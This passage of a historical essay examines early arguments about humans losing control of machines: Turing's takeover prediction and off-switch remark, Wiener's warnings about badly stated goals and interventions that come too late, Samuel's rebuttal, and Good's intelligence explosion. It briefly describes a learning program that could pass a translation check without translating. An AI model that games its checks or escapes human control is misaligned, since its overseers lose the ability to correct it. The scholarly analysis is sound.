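The reference to *Erewhon* may be meant to supply the missing step. In the treatise within Butler's novel, people gradually hand power to machines because each improvement is useful to them. Turing's lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 describes something similar in computing itself. In the passages that Gonçalves quotes, Turing divided those who would work with his planned computer into "masters", who would write its instructions, and "servants", who would feed it cards. He said the computer would in time take over the work of both. Devices that read data directly could do the servants' work. The masters were also liable to be replaced, because once any technique becomes routine, someone can write instructions that let the computer carry it out.

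This gives a believable account of how decisions might pass from people to machines without a struggle, but it falls somewhat short of loss of control. Someone who lets a computer write its own instructions may still choose what it works on, and may go back to writing them himself. If Turing meant control in Butler's sense, he expected that people would stop making the decisions, and he left open whether they could take them back. He borrowed the prediction from Butler's novel but left out its remedy, in which the Erewhonians read the treatise and took back the decisions by destroying their advanced machines.

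### Turing's answer to Lovelace

Lovelace's objection would defeat this argument at an early step, because a machine that does only what people know how to order it to do can hardly take decisions away from them. The objection still had supporters in 1951. In May and June of that year, the BBC broadcast five talks by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, its most intellectual service. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) compares the surviving texts and finds that the first three speakers each judged Lovelace's remark differently. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, accepted it and told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Newman doubted it, because a program of moderate length can lead to calculations so complex that even its author cannot predict their course.

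Turing spoke third, on 15 May. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he agreed that Lovelace's remark described how people used computers at the time. Mathematicians planned the whole procedure in advance and preferred to have as little doubt as possible about what would happen. But Turing argued that this practice did not show how people could use the machines.

Lovelace had said the Engine could do whatever people know how to order it to do, and Turing also noticed that readers tend to take this to mean "only what we know how to order". He thought this stronger claim was false. A machine can do only what people order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but those people need not know what the consequences will be. Similarly, a seed can grow even if the person who planted it doesn't understand germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had expected,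 Turing was inclined to credit the machine with originating it.

Turing had worked out this answer in 1950. He wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", often because he had calculated hastily what they would do. He blamed the view that machines cannot surprise us on the false assumption that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this mistake. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they had not yet tried.

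That program would baffle an outsider, though its author could read its instructions. A learning machine is a stronger case, because even its teacher is largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. Turing thought the teacher could still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent, but he contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also explained how a machine that follows fixed rules can change its rules by learning. The basic rules stay fixed, and learning changes lesser rules that are only temporarily valid. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which ordinary laws can change.

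These arguments refute the claim that people will always know what their machines will do, but they do not show that people will be unable to order a machine to do something else. People can still stop a machine whose behavior they cannot predict, though they may not recognize a problem until it has spread. Unpredictability therefore makes control harder but not impossible, and Turing did not claim more than that in either work.

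### Turning off the power

Turing's BBC talk comes closest to the question of whether people could stop a machine cleverer than themselves. In most of it, he argued that a digital computer could deserve to be called a brain. Computers are universal machines, he reasoned, so one with the right program would behave like a brain, provided that a brain is itself roughly a kind of calculating machine. He acknowledged three weak points in this argument. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes a brain's behaviour unpredictable even in theory. A computer able to imitate a brain would probably need at least a hundred times the capacity of the Manchester machine. And nobody knew how to write the program, though Turing expected that someone would eventually work it out.

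Near the end, Turing turned to what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines, which amounted to people disliking the idea. He conceded that they had some reason to. If a machine could think, it might be more intelligent than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility that the pig or the rat might one day supersede human beings. Hardly anyone disputes that possibility, but people have lived with pigs and rats for so long that they no longer worry about it. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which was "remote but not astronomically remote".

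Turing's remark about the power supply qualifies the prediction in his other lecture. He accepted, at least for the purpose of the sentence, that people might remain in control of machines more intelligent than themselves, so he did not think that greater intelligence automatically led to control. He thought people would be humiliated even if they could turn off the power, but he did not discuss whether turning it off would work. They would have to do so at the right moments, and his own account of learning machines suggests that these might be hard to recognise, because the person at the switch may not know what is going on inside the machine.

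Turing's time estimates in the two talks are also compatible. He gives a thousand years as the outer limit for the danger to arrive in one, and says in the other that machines would not take long to outstrip people once machine thinking had started.

Few listeners probably took the talk as a warning. Jones estimates that a typical Third Programme broadcast had around 90,000 listeners in 1949. The only review he could find, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC weekly *The Listener*, complained that Turing was misusing words, because saying that a machine thinks defines thought as a mechanical process. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine but said it did not frighten him. According to Turing's mother, Turing did not listen to the first broadcast but found the courage to listen to the repeat in July.

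### Forecast or satire

Many later readers have taken the closing lines of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a serious forecast, and the wording supports them. Turing marked which steps he thought only probable, introduced his conclusion with "therefore", and said that people would "have to expect" it. He had already told *The Times* in June 1949 that the machines of the day were "only a foretaste of what is to come", and that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete on equal terms in any field of the human intellect.

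Some experts on Turing have taken his prediction less seriously. Copeland called it "comic-strip stuff" in 2004, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot described it in 2015 as "gentle mockery" with a serious edge. Gonçalves thinks both underrate it. He reads it as satire of intellectuals who feared for their standing and would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power.

There is good evidence that Turing was aiming his prediction at intellectuals. Just before saying that machines would take control, he predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He assured them that they would be mistaken, because there would be "plenty to do" in trying to keep their intelligence up to the machines' standard. In the version of the text that Gonçalves quotes, they would also be busy trying to understand what the machines were saying. This reassurance was hardly sincere,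 and Turing gave it on a programme whose regular panel included two mathematicians and a philosopher. In 1947 he had told the London Mathematical Society that the "masters" who programmed computers might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In 1948 he observed that intellectual people were as unwilling as others to admit that mankind could have rivals, and had more to lose. In 1950 he wrote that people who found the prospect of thinking machines too dreadful needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls.

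Turing's mention of *Erewhon* may have been a reply to a critic. In 1949 he had answered Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon who denied that a machine could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, then wrote to *The Times* urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research. He warned that people might have to guard themselves against hostile machines "like Butler's Erewhonians". Two years later Turing ended a lecture he had called heretical by telling people to expect what Butler had described. *Erewhon* had been a favourite of his since his youth, so he did not need Trethowan to remind him of it, but he may have enjoyed using it against such an opponent.

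Gonçalves thinks Turing believed that such machines were possible, and does not conclude that he was only joking. A colleague remembered that "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled" in Turing. The satire, which tells intellectuals that they will have to struggle to keep up with machines, works only if machines might really overtake them. The ironic tone is therefore weak evidence that Turing doubted his prediction.

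Gonçalves goes further, and is less convincing, in arguing that Turing welcomed a humiliating lesson for chauvinists, and above all for intellectuals in dominant positions, more than for humanity as a whole. He adds that machines which learned from their own experience, under individual owners, could help to spread power more evenly. But in the BBC talk Turing spoke of humbling people "as a species", and his comparison with being superseded by pigs or rats applies to professors and labourers alike. Gonçalves's evidence for individual ownership includes a recollection that Turing imagined proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning, as parents do with children. That is slight support for a political programme. Nothing in the closing passage of the 1951 lecture concerns the distribution of power among people, and owners would not hold power if the machines were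 in control.

The irony does help explain why Turing's prediction contains no warning. Butler's treatise writer wanted to destroy the machines, and Trethowan wanted scientists to disown the research. But Turing wanted the work to go ahead, and he proposed no precaution beyond the passing remark about the power supply. At the end of his 1950 paper he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and asked whether to start by teaching them chess or English.

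## Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning and Arthur Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned that people might fail to stop a machine less intelligent than themselves if it worked faster than they could follow and they had stated its goal badly. Turing had not given this warning, and his own prediction depended on machines becoming more intelligent than people. Both men thought that machines could learn and could surprise the people who built them.

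### The unpublished essay of 1949 and the paper of 1952

Wiener had automatic factories and weapons in mind, whereas the machine in Turing's 1951 lecture could only type. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) described the fast computer as in principle an ideal central nervous system for automatic machinery. It could take input from photoelectric cells or thermometers, and its output could drive motors.

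In 1949 *The New York Times* invited Wiener to write about the coming machine age. Lester Markel, its Sunday editor, disliked the first draft, so Wiener wrote a second. The editors then asked him to send the first one again so they could combine the two. Wiener, who was in Mexico, gave up the project. A scholar found the second draft in MIT's archives in December 2012, and the newspaper then printed excerpts.

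In his essay *The Machine Age*, Wiener (1949) compared the electronic computer with an abacus and an office calculating machine. He thought it differed from the office machine only in its speed and its much more complicated inner connections. He expected such computers to run factories soon, with almost no employees. Gauges would measure what the machinery was actually doing, and the computer would use the readings to adjust it. Engineers could also let the machine's own performance change its instructions, so that it learned.

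He then gave two reasons for fear. The first was that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". The second was that machines that learn might disobey, since "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance". A learning machine could be both too obedient and disobedient if it kept to the goal that people set but pursued it in ways they would have forbidden. Wiener also remarked that a genie would not willingly go back into its bottle, and that people had no reason to expect it to be well disposed to them.

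By 1952 Wiener was calmer. Samuel's *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) comments on Wiener's paper of the same title and quotes its main conclusions. Wiener saw no reason why the age of the machine should not be a time of great prosperity and culture, provided that people kept their primacy over their means of production. He thought computers were at a much lower level of organisation than the human body and posed no danger from "an independent will and purpose", since they could only give material form to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". He also denied that machines were about to take over translation, or the work of file clerks and librarians, without human help.

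Wiener had thus already conceded, eight years before Samuel raised the point against him, that machines had no will of their own.

### A program that beat its programmer

On 27 December 1959 Wiener lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal, *Science*, printed an adapted version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, a version of Lovelace's objection. Many people took this to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference and a change of policy, so they had laughed at Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take control. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's time had supplied only power, while those of 1960 also did some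 thinking and communicating.

Wiener's main evidence was a program for playing checkers (draughts) written by Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who later answered him. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book with a preface dated August 1963, he explained how such a program works. At each turn it scores each legal move. The score combines several features of the resulting position, such as how much of the board the player commands, how freely the pieces can move, and how many pieces are left. Each feature has a weight, a number for how much it matters.

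Wiener suggested that these three weights might be 10, 3 and 2, or 9, 4 and 4. Suppose that one move scores 2 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces, while another scores 1, 2 and 2. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, the first move is worth 20 + 3 + 0 = 23 and the second is worth 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, so the program plays the first. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, the first move is worth 18 + 4 + 0 = 22 and the second is worth 9 + 8 + 8 = 25, so the program plays the second.

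A program that never changes its weights plays rigidly, so a trick that beats it once will always beat it. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, calculates which weights would have favoured the positions that led to wins, and continues playing with those weights. The programmer writes the rule for adjusting the weights but does not choose the weights that result.

According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play, programs of this kind could play markedly better than their programmers. He concluded that they escaped from "the completely effective control of the man who has made them". They were still clumsy at finishing a game, because they used the same strategy throughout.

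Losing at checkers is a very mild loss of control. Samuel could still switch the computer off, change the program or refuse to play. He had lost only the ability to foresee its moves well enough to beat it, and Wiener reported that Samuel, who was no expert at checkers, later studied the game a little more and beat his program again. The example does refute the belief that a machine cannot outdo the person who instructed it, which is mainly what Wiener used it for.

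Wiener distinguished levels of judgement in a game, from single moves to strategy to the question of how far back a player should look for useful experience. Engineers had built good machines with a fixed policy and were beginning to build machines that improved their policy by learning. He saw no definite limit to how far machines could rise through these levels, but he expected the brain to remain better at some level "for a long time at least". He also saw a drawback in such programming, which left the designer and the operator without a working understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions.

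### Understanding that arrives too late

Wiener conceded to his opponents that people may in principle be unable to build any machine "the elements of whose behavior we cannot comprehend sooner or later". But he argued that understanding a machine might take longer than the machine needs to finish its work, and he could not guarantee that it would take less than years or even generations. People could criticise the machine in theory, but their criticism might be useless until long after it mattered. A driver who sees a wall too late to stop has the same problem, even with working brakes.

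Wiener explained the problem through feedback, the use of information about an action's results to correct the next one. People rely on it to steer, walk and run businesses. He compared a person without such information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disorder of the nervous system. The patient's muscles may be sound, but the patient gets no information from them about the body's position and so cannot stand up. In the same way, the owner of a machine may have a working off switch and still not know, until too late, when to use it.

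Wiener's example from business was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even if the machines don't compute quickly, because they keep making bottles while news of falling sales is slow to reach him. So Wiener's argument covers any case in which harm builds up faster than people learn of it, whether because the machine is fast or because the information is slow.

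A fast program can do serious damage before anyone presses its off switch. Suppose a firm's share-trading program has a mistake that makes it lose $20 on every trade. At 100 trades a second, it loses $2,000 a second. A supervisor has a switch that stops the program instantly, but her screen shows new figures only every 10 seconds, she needs 20 seconds to see that the losses are more than an ordinary bad spell, and she takes another 10 seconds to decide and press the switch. In those 40 seconds the firm loses $80,000. If it had only $50,000, it was ruined after 25 seconds, 15 seconds before she pressed the switch. A clerk following the same bad rule at one trade a minute would have lost $20 in that time.

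In general, the switch saves the firm only if the supervisor acts before the firm's reserves run out, which here takes $50,000 ÷ $2,000 per second = 25 seconds. With better training she might act within 20 seconds and save the last $10,000. But if the firm then buys a program ten times as fast, she has 2.5 seconds.

The same figures illustrate Wiener's concession. Each trade is simple, and the supervisor could find out why the program made it. If this takes her one minute per trade, she needs about 67 hours to review the 4,000 trades the program made in 40 seconds. An hour of trading would take her 6,000 hours to review, or about three years of full-time work. She would eventually understand the program, but only long after the firm had failed.

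The firm could get round the difficulty by making the program ask permission before each trade, but it would then lose the speed for which it bought the program. It could also add an automatic limit that stops all trading once losses reach $10,000, after five seconds. Wiener discussed safeguards of this type, then known as "failsafe" devices, and compared them to a pump designed to fail by emptying itself instead of exploding. He thought them legitimate and useful against a danger that people understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised. The loss limit, for instance, would do nothing if the program were running up debts that did not yet count as losses. The time argument therefore shows that an off switch in human hands may not be enough and that the alternatives require foresight, but not that control is impossible.

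Poor monitoring can have the same result even when the machine is not especially fast. Suppose a company sets several programs to work on a task, and for a few days they damage another firm's computers. If nobody checks on them until the following week, the company learns of the harm only after the programs have finished.

This problem applies more to the bottle factory than to the trading program. The company could have stopped the programs at any time, and a daily check might have ended the damage on the first day. Such a case would fit Wiener's claim that control depends on timely information, but it would not show that people can't get that information in time.

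### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's second argument explains why a machine that works as designed is still likely to do something people don't want, so that a delay in stopping it would do harm. He thought it quite possible that countries would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

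This argument is better than his general remarks about magic because it gives a reason why the stated goal would differ from the real one. People have to write the rules of a war game before they know what such a war is like. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener added that nobody was an expert in atomic warfare, because nobody had lived through a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. He also noted that generals had a motive for underestimating the destruction, since an unwinnable war leaves the army and navy with little purpose.

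For the general case, Wiener relied on old stories in which magic grants exactly what people ask for. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch water, then nearly drowns because he doesn't know the words that stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener took the lesson that a machine would likewise ignore any condition its user forgot to state.

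The stories are illustrations and cannot show how often people will state their goals badly. In checkers the goal is clear, because the rules settle who has won. Wiener saw that the difficulty begins when success depends on human judgement, and he gave the example of machine translation. One could test a machine that translates English into Danish by having a second machine translate the result back and checking that the meaning is unchanged. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that left every word in English would pass it perfectly, and a program that learned by trying to pass the test could learn to do the same while following its instructions.

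Wiener's arguments about time and purpose depend on each other. People have a chance to notice and correct a badly stated goal if the machine is slow, and a fast machine with exactly the right goal needs no correcting. Wiener combined the two arguments in the article's best-known sentence, where he wrote that if people use a machine whose operation they "cannot efficiently interfere" with once it has started, they need to be certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". This requirement applies only if people can't intervene, so someone who can't be certain of the goal may choose to keep the power to intervene.

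Wiener also compared machines to slaves. People want a slave to be intelligent, so as to be useful, and also obedient, but he observed that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that in ancient times a clever Greek philosopher must often have dominated the less intelligent Roman who owned him. Similarly, he thought, as machines became more efficient and worked at a higher level, the rule of machines that Butler foresaw would come nearer.

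The comparison with the Greek slave is less convincing. A slave might dominate his master because he had wishes of his own, such as freedom or comfort, and was clever enough to fulfill them. Wiener had denied in 1952 that computers had an independent will, and the 1960 article gives no reason to think they had acquired one. A slave might also dominate because his master relied on his advice and stopped thinking for himself. That could happen with a machine, but the cause would be the master's laziness, and a master who kept thinking for himself could avoid it. In *God and Golem, Inc.* the mechanical slave is instead dangerous because it obeys perfectly and will never reprove its owner, even with "a questioning glance".

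Wiener ended the article by discussing scientists themselves. He noted that two partners who work at very different speeds will have trouble whichever of them is faster. A person is slower than a computer, but an individual scientist is faster than the development of science, where fifty years are like a day, and can see only a small part of what his work will lead to. Wiener therefore rejected the "naive assumption" that it is always better to use new powers as fast as possible. Unlike Turing, who had also expected trouble, he asked scientists to make a serious effort to imagine where those powers might lead.

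### Samuel's refutation

The lecture made headlines. According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on past fears of technology, the coverage presented Wiener as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler. Arthur Samuel had good reason to reply, because Wiener had built much of his case on Samuel's program. *Science* published Samuel's refutation on 16 September 1960.

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of Samuel's reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". Unless it breaks down, he argued, nothing comes out that people have not put in. Pessimists Archive shows that he included the words "Wiener to the contrary" in that sentence. He held that any intentions a machine may seem to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by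 following the programmer's rules. A machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel concluded that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

This is a fair description of Samuel's own program. He had chosen the goal of winning at checkers, the features to weigh and the method of adjusting the weights. The program's later preference for one set of weights over another was a subsidiary intention in his sense. His reply also refutes the slave comparison, to the extent that the comparison depends on machines having wishes of their own.

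Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's argument from purpose. Wiener was worried about the difference between what people specify and what they want, and Samuel's phrase "as specified in advance" covers only what they specify. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" wished for £200 and received it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that wins the war game on points may likewise carry out its programmer's stated intention, and derive its subsidiary intentions correctly, while the country is destroyed. Samuel's account makes this danger easier to see, because machines that take all their goals from programmers will also take on the programmers' mistakes.

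Samuel's reply also does not answer the argument about time. Where a machine's intention came from does not affect how quickly people can find out that the machine is acting on it. In the example above, the supervisor is too late even though the trading program has no will.

Samuel's final choice between magic and mechanical humans leaves out Wiener's position, which is that people can write rules without working out everything that follows from them. Turing had argued the same in 1950 and 1951. Machines can therefore surprise their programmers without magic. The claim is about what programmers know, so it implies nothing about human free will.

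A defender of Samuel could make a stronger case by arguing that if machines do only what programmers instruct them to do, programmers can also instruct them to stop when losses mount, to report at intervals, or to leave certain matters to people. The danger would then be an ordinary problem of careful engineering. Wiener did not deny that such instructions could help, but he thought they demanded much more foresight than people usually need. People normally look ahead only so far, he pointed out, and then look again as new difficulties arise. Someone designing a machine that will run to the end without further guidance has to foresee every step at the start. The disagreement is therefore about how well people can foresee the results of their instructions, and a general statement about what machines are cannot settle it.

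Wiener also answered the remark that nothing comes out which has not been put in, though he did not mention Samuel's article. He agreed that, in one sense, the designer and programmer had built the checkers program's unexpected intelligence into it. But he argued that the programmer had not explicitly foreseen all its new habits. A programmer who had "should have no difficulty in defeating his own creation", yet Samuel's program had beaten Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period.

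### Wiener's last warnings

*God and Golem, Inc.* grew out of lectures at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar near Paris that summer. Wiener discussed three subjects where he thought cybernetics touched on religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the cooperation of people and machines.

The second subject, machines that reproduce, bears on Butler, whose argument needed such machines. Wiener sketched a method for copying an electrical device of unknown construction. One feeds the same random signal into the device and into a set of simple known circuits, then measures how closely each circuit's output matches the device's. The measurements determine the proportions for combining the circuits so that together they behave like the original. If the measurements set these proportions directly, the copying needs no human judgement. Small errors in a copy would pass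 into later copies, so machines could in principle evolve by natural selection. Wiener offered this as proof that such copying was possible and drew no warning from it. The warnings in the book concern what people do with machines they own.

Wiener's main target was the "gadget worshiper", an organiser who admires machines because they are quick and never talk back. He suspected that such people wanted more than speed and accuracy. They also wished to escape responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to a device that people can't fully understand but think objective. He expected the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war to soothe his conscience in this way. This problem differs from being too slow to stop a machine, because such a person could stop it but has a reason not to.

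Wiener's remedy was to keep people involved while a process was running. He argued that people usually get what they want by comparing their progress with their aims and turning back before it is too late. Catastrophe is much more likely when the whole process runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatically steered car unless it had a handle that let him take over if it headed for a tree. For machine translation, he recommended that an expert human translator teach and correct the machine, which might later need less help. He still wanted every translation office to have a linguist whose judgement could be trusted, because on important matters even a small chance of error could have serious consequences.

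He also expected machines to demand more thought from people, rather than provide "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance. He argued that technical weakness had so far protected humanity from much of its own folly, because people could not carry out many of their foolish aims. As engineers became better at achieving human purposes, people would have to state those purposes more carefully.

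An interviewer asked Wiener in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (24 February 1964) whether computers might one day get the upper hand. He said there was definitely such a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude, and that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness". If people turned out to be less smart than their machines, "that isn't our being assassinated by the machine. That will be suicide." He thought machines would not learn more than people for a long time, if ever, and that if they did, it would be because people had stopped learning.

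The interviewer asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind. "If we let them," Wiener replied, adding that they would do so only if people arranged for it. He distrusted plans for a machine that would signal when to push the button. He wanted systems that would show the results of pushing it in many different circumstances and, above all, when not to push it.

He also said that people could not go back, because they could never destroy the knowledge of how to build computers. But he distinguished this knowledge from its use, saying that people had held back an advance more than once and did not have to use a new weapon at once. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, similarly said in the same magazine that stopping computer technology would be like trying to keep a river from reaching the sea, and that people should build dams to control the flow.

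For Wiener, losing control of a machine meant being unable to correct it in time, either because people learn too late what it is doing or because they have stopped paying attention. He thought both could happen, but that people could prevent them with hard thinking and some restraint. His warning is a conditional form of the expectation claim, because people should expect disaster if they give machines irreversible tasks with carelessly stated goals. It is not an impossibility claim, since his advice would then make no sense.

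### Samuel's verdict in 1981

Wiener died in 1964. In March 1981 Samuel, by then at Stanford, sent comments on the 1952 paper to P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh who had asked him for a review. Samuel called the paper level-headed but thought that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He wrote that it was an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that the computer had contributed greatly to progress.

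The second half of this verdict is easy to accept, and Wiener probably would have accepted it too, since he had never denied that machines could be useful. The first half is harder to accept because, although no machine had started a nuclear war by 1981, Wiener's warning was about what would happen if people gave such decisions to machines, and the absence of a war is weak evidence about that. Samuel himself listed reasons why computers had not yet taken over much of the work Wiener had in mind. The fully automatic factory, for instance, had not arrived, partly because engineers had underestimated how much factory work depends on vision. So 1981 was too early to judge what would happen once machines acted widely and quickly without supervision.

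Samuel gave a different assessment in a draft kept among his papers. He noted that engineers were closing the gap in size and complexity between computers and the brain, and that computers would soon enter many fields that Wiener had thought closed to them. He feared that Wiener's obsession would have been "greatly increased" if Wiener had foreseen this. He still thought that Wiener's followers were doing science a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener had also blamed people for those failings, so the two men were closer on this point than Samuel supposed.

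## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1998

Wiener and Samuel argued about a checkers program that could adjust its own play but could not design a better computer. The British statistician I. J. Good asked what would happen once a machine could design machines better than people can. He thought each machine would then very quickly produce a better one, and in 1965 he called this an "intelligence explosion". His reasoning supports one step in Turing's 1951 prediction, that machines would soon outstrip people once machine thinking had started.

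Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of his time at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. They talked about intelligent machines and played chess, and after the war both joined Newman in Manchester.

### The IBM lecture

Good described the intelligence explosion on 17 December 1958, in a lecture at an IBM research laboratory, before the 1962 talks to which Barrat dates the idea. IBM printed the text in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. In it Good (1959) mainly discussed the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to train by reward. Good was cautious about the results, since Rosenblatt had withdrawn his theorems and had not yet properly reported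 his experiments. He still favoured the approach, partly because engineers might be able to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it.

At the end of the lecture he imagined a machine "good enough" to design an even better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. An "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He said that whether this led to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on "how the problem is handled by the machines".

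In this account the machines' conduct decides the outcome, so people have already lost control in one important sense. They can influence the outcome only beforehand, by giving the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which Good called the important thing. He did not say how to do this. Wiener's article, published a year later, shows why it is difficult, since a machine might satisfy such a loosely stated goal in a way nobody wanted.

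Good also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was near a critical size. If so, people would go very quickly from having no very capable machine to having a great many. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would "lengthen the transition period" and give people time to adapt. Machines of moderate ability would start the transition earlier rather than delay its end. Good did not discuss whether the same research might also bring the explosion closer.

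Good guessed that developing a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that it would be done within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

### One oracle under the United Nations

Good's next account was *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay in a 1962 collection, *The Scientist Speculates*. He began with Lovelace's objection, which he knew as a cliché at computing conferences, that computers merely follow their programs unless they break down. He thought it had been useful for explaining early computers but had "begun to wear thin". One of his examples was a program's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Given a triangle AOB with OA = OB, the program compared it with itself read in the opposite order, as BOA. Since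 OA = OB, OB = OA and the angle at O is the same in both, the two triangles are congruent, so the angles at A and B are equal. Good thought that some such proofs were better than those the programmers would have found.

He then argued that the hardest part of building an intelligent machine would come early. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. So the main problem might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably then reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton or better with "a further small percentage increase in cost". They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one.

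The argument from evolution is weak, because the time evolution spent on a stage may be a poor guide to how hard engineers will find it. Its one useful point is that if engineers can reach the human level by enlarging a machine, nothing obvious would make them stop there.

Good expected "an explosive development in science", meaning far faster progress than ever before. Machines that were properly "motivated" could give political and economic advice, which people would need because the machines themselves would cause overpopulation and unemployment. He answered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives by saying that homing missiles behave as if they had motives.

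Good wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because he saw a danger that several machines would come into conflict. But he was not worried about America and Russia each building one, because he thought the two machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He thought this could lead to world government.

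The joke exposes a gap in Good's plan, which covers who should own the machine but not whether any owner could control it. Neither government controls machines that can merge on their own initiative across the most hostile border of the time, and it is hard to see why the United Nations would do better.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but allowed that he might be wrong and that machines might remain no more than "fantastically useful". One possible reason for a ceiling, which he considered in a note, was that a real or artificial brain with too many neurons might run into insurmountable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", just as firms and countries can grow too large. This would explain why people as a whole are not cleverer, but he preferred other explanations, such as that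 a larger head would make a person top-heavy, which is no obstacle for a machine. An editor of the book added that some problems might be so hard that even a very capable artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a long time.

### The paragraph of 1965

Good's best-known text, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963 and appeared as a long chapter in the series *Advances in Computers*. Most of it presents a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, which Good hoped would help engineers build a large artificial neural network. The argument about the intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning.

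Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

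Good's definition counts engineering among the things an ultraintelligent machine does better than anybody, so he did not have to show that a clever machine would also be clever at engineering. This makes the first step of his argument safe, but it makes the machine harder to build. A program that plays chess, proves theorems and writes poetry better than any person does not meet the definition if it is a mediocre engineer.

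The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time. Large groups of people design computers, and a machine may surpass each member of a group without surpassing the group. Suppose that 1,000 engineers spent five years on the first ultraintelligent machine, and that it can do the work of 50 of them. Designing an equally difficult successor alone would take it 100 years. To make human designers obsolete, it would need to be much faster or exist in many copies. Good could reply that "far surpass" covers this, or that the owners would build more machines. Both replies are reasonable, but under either one, his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on the cost of running the machine.

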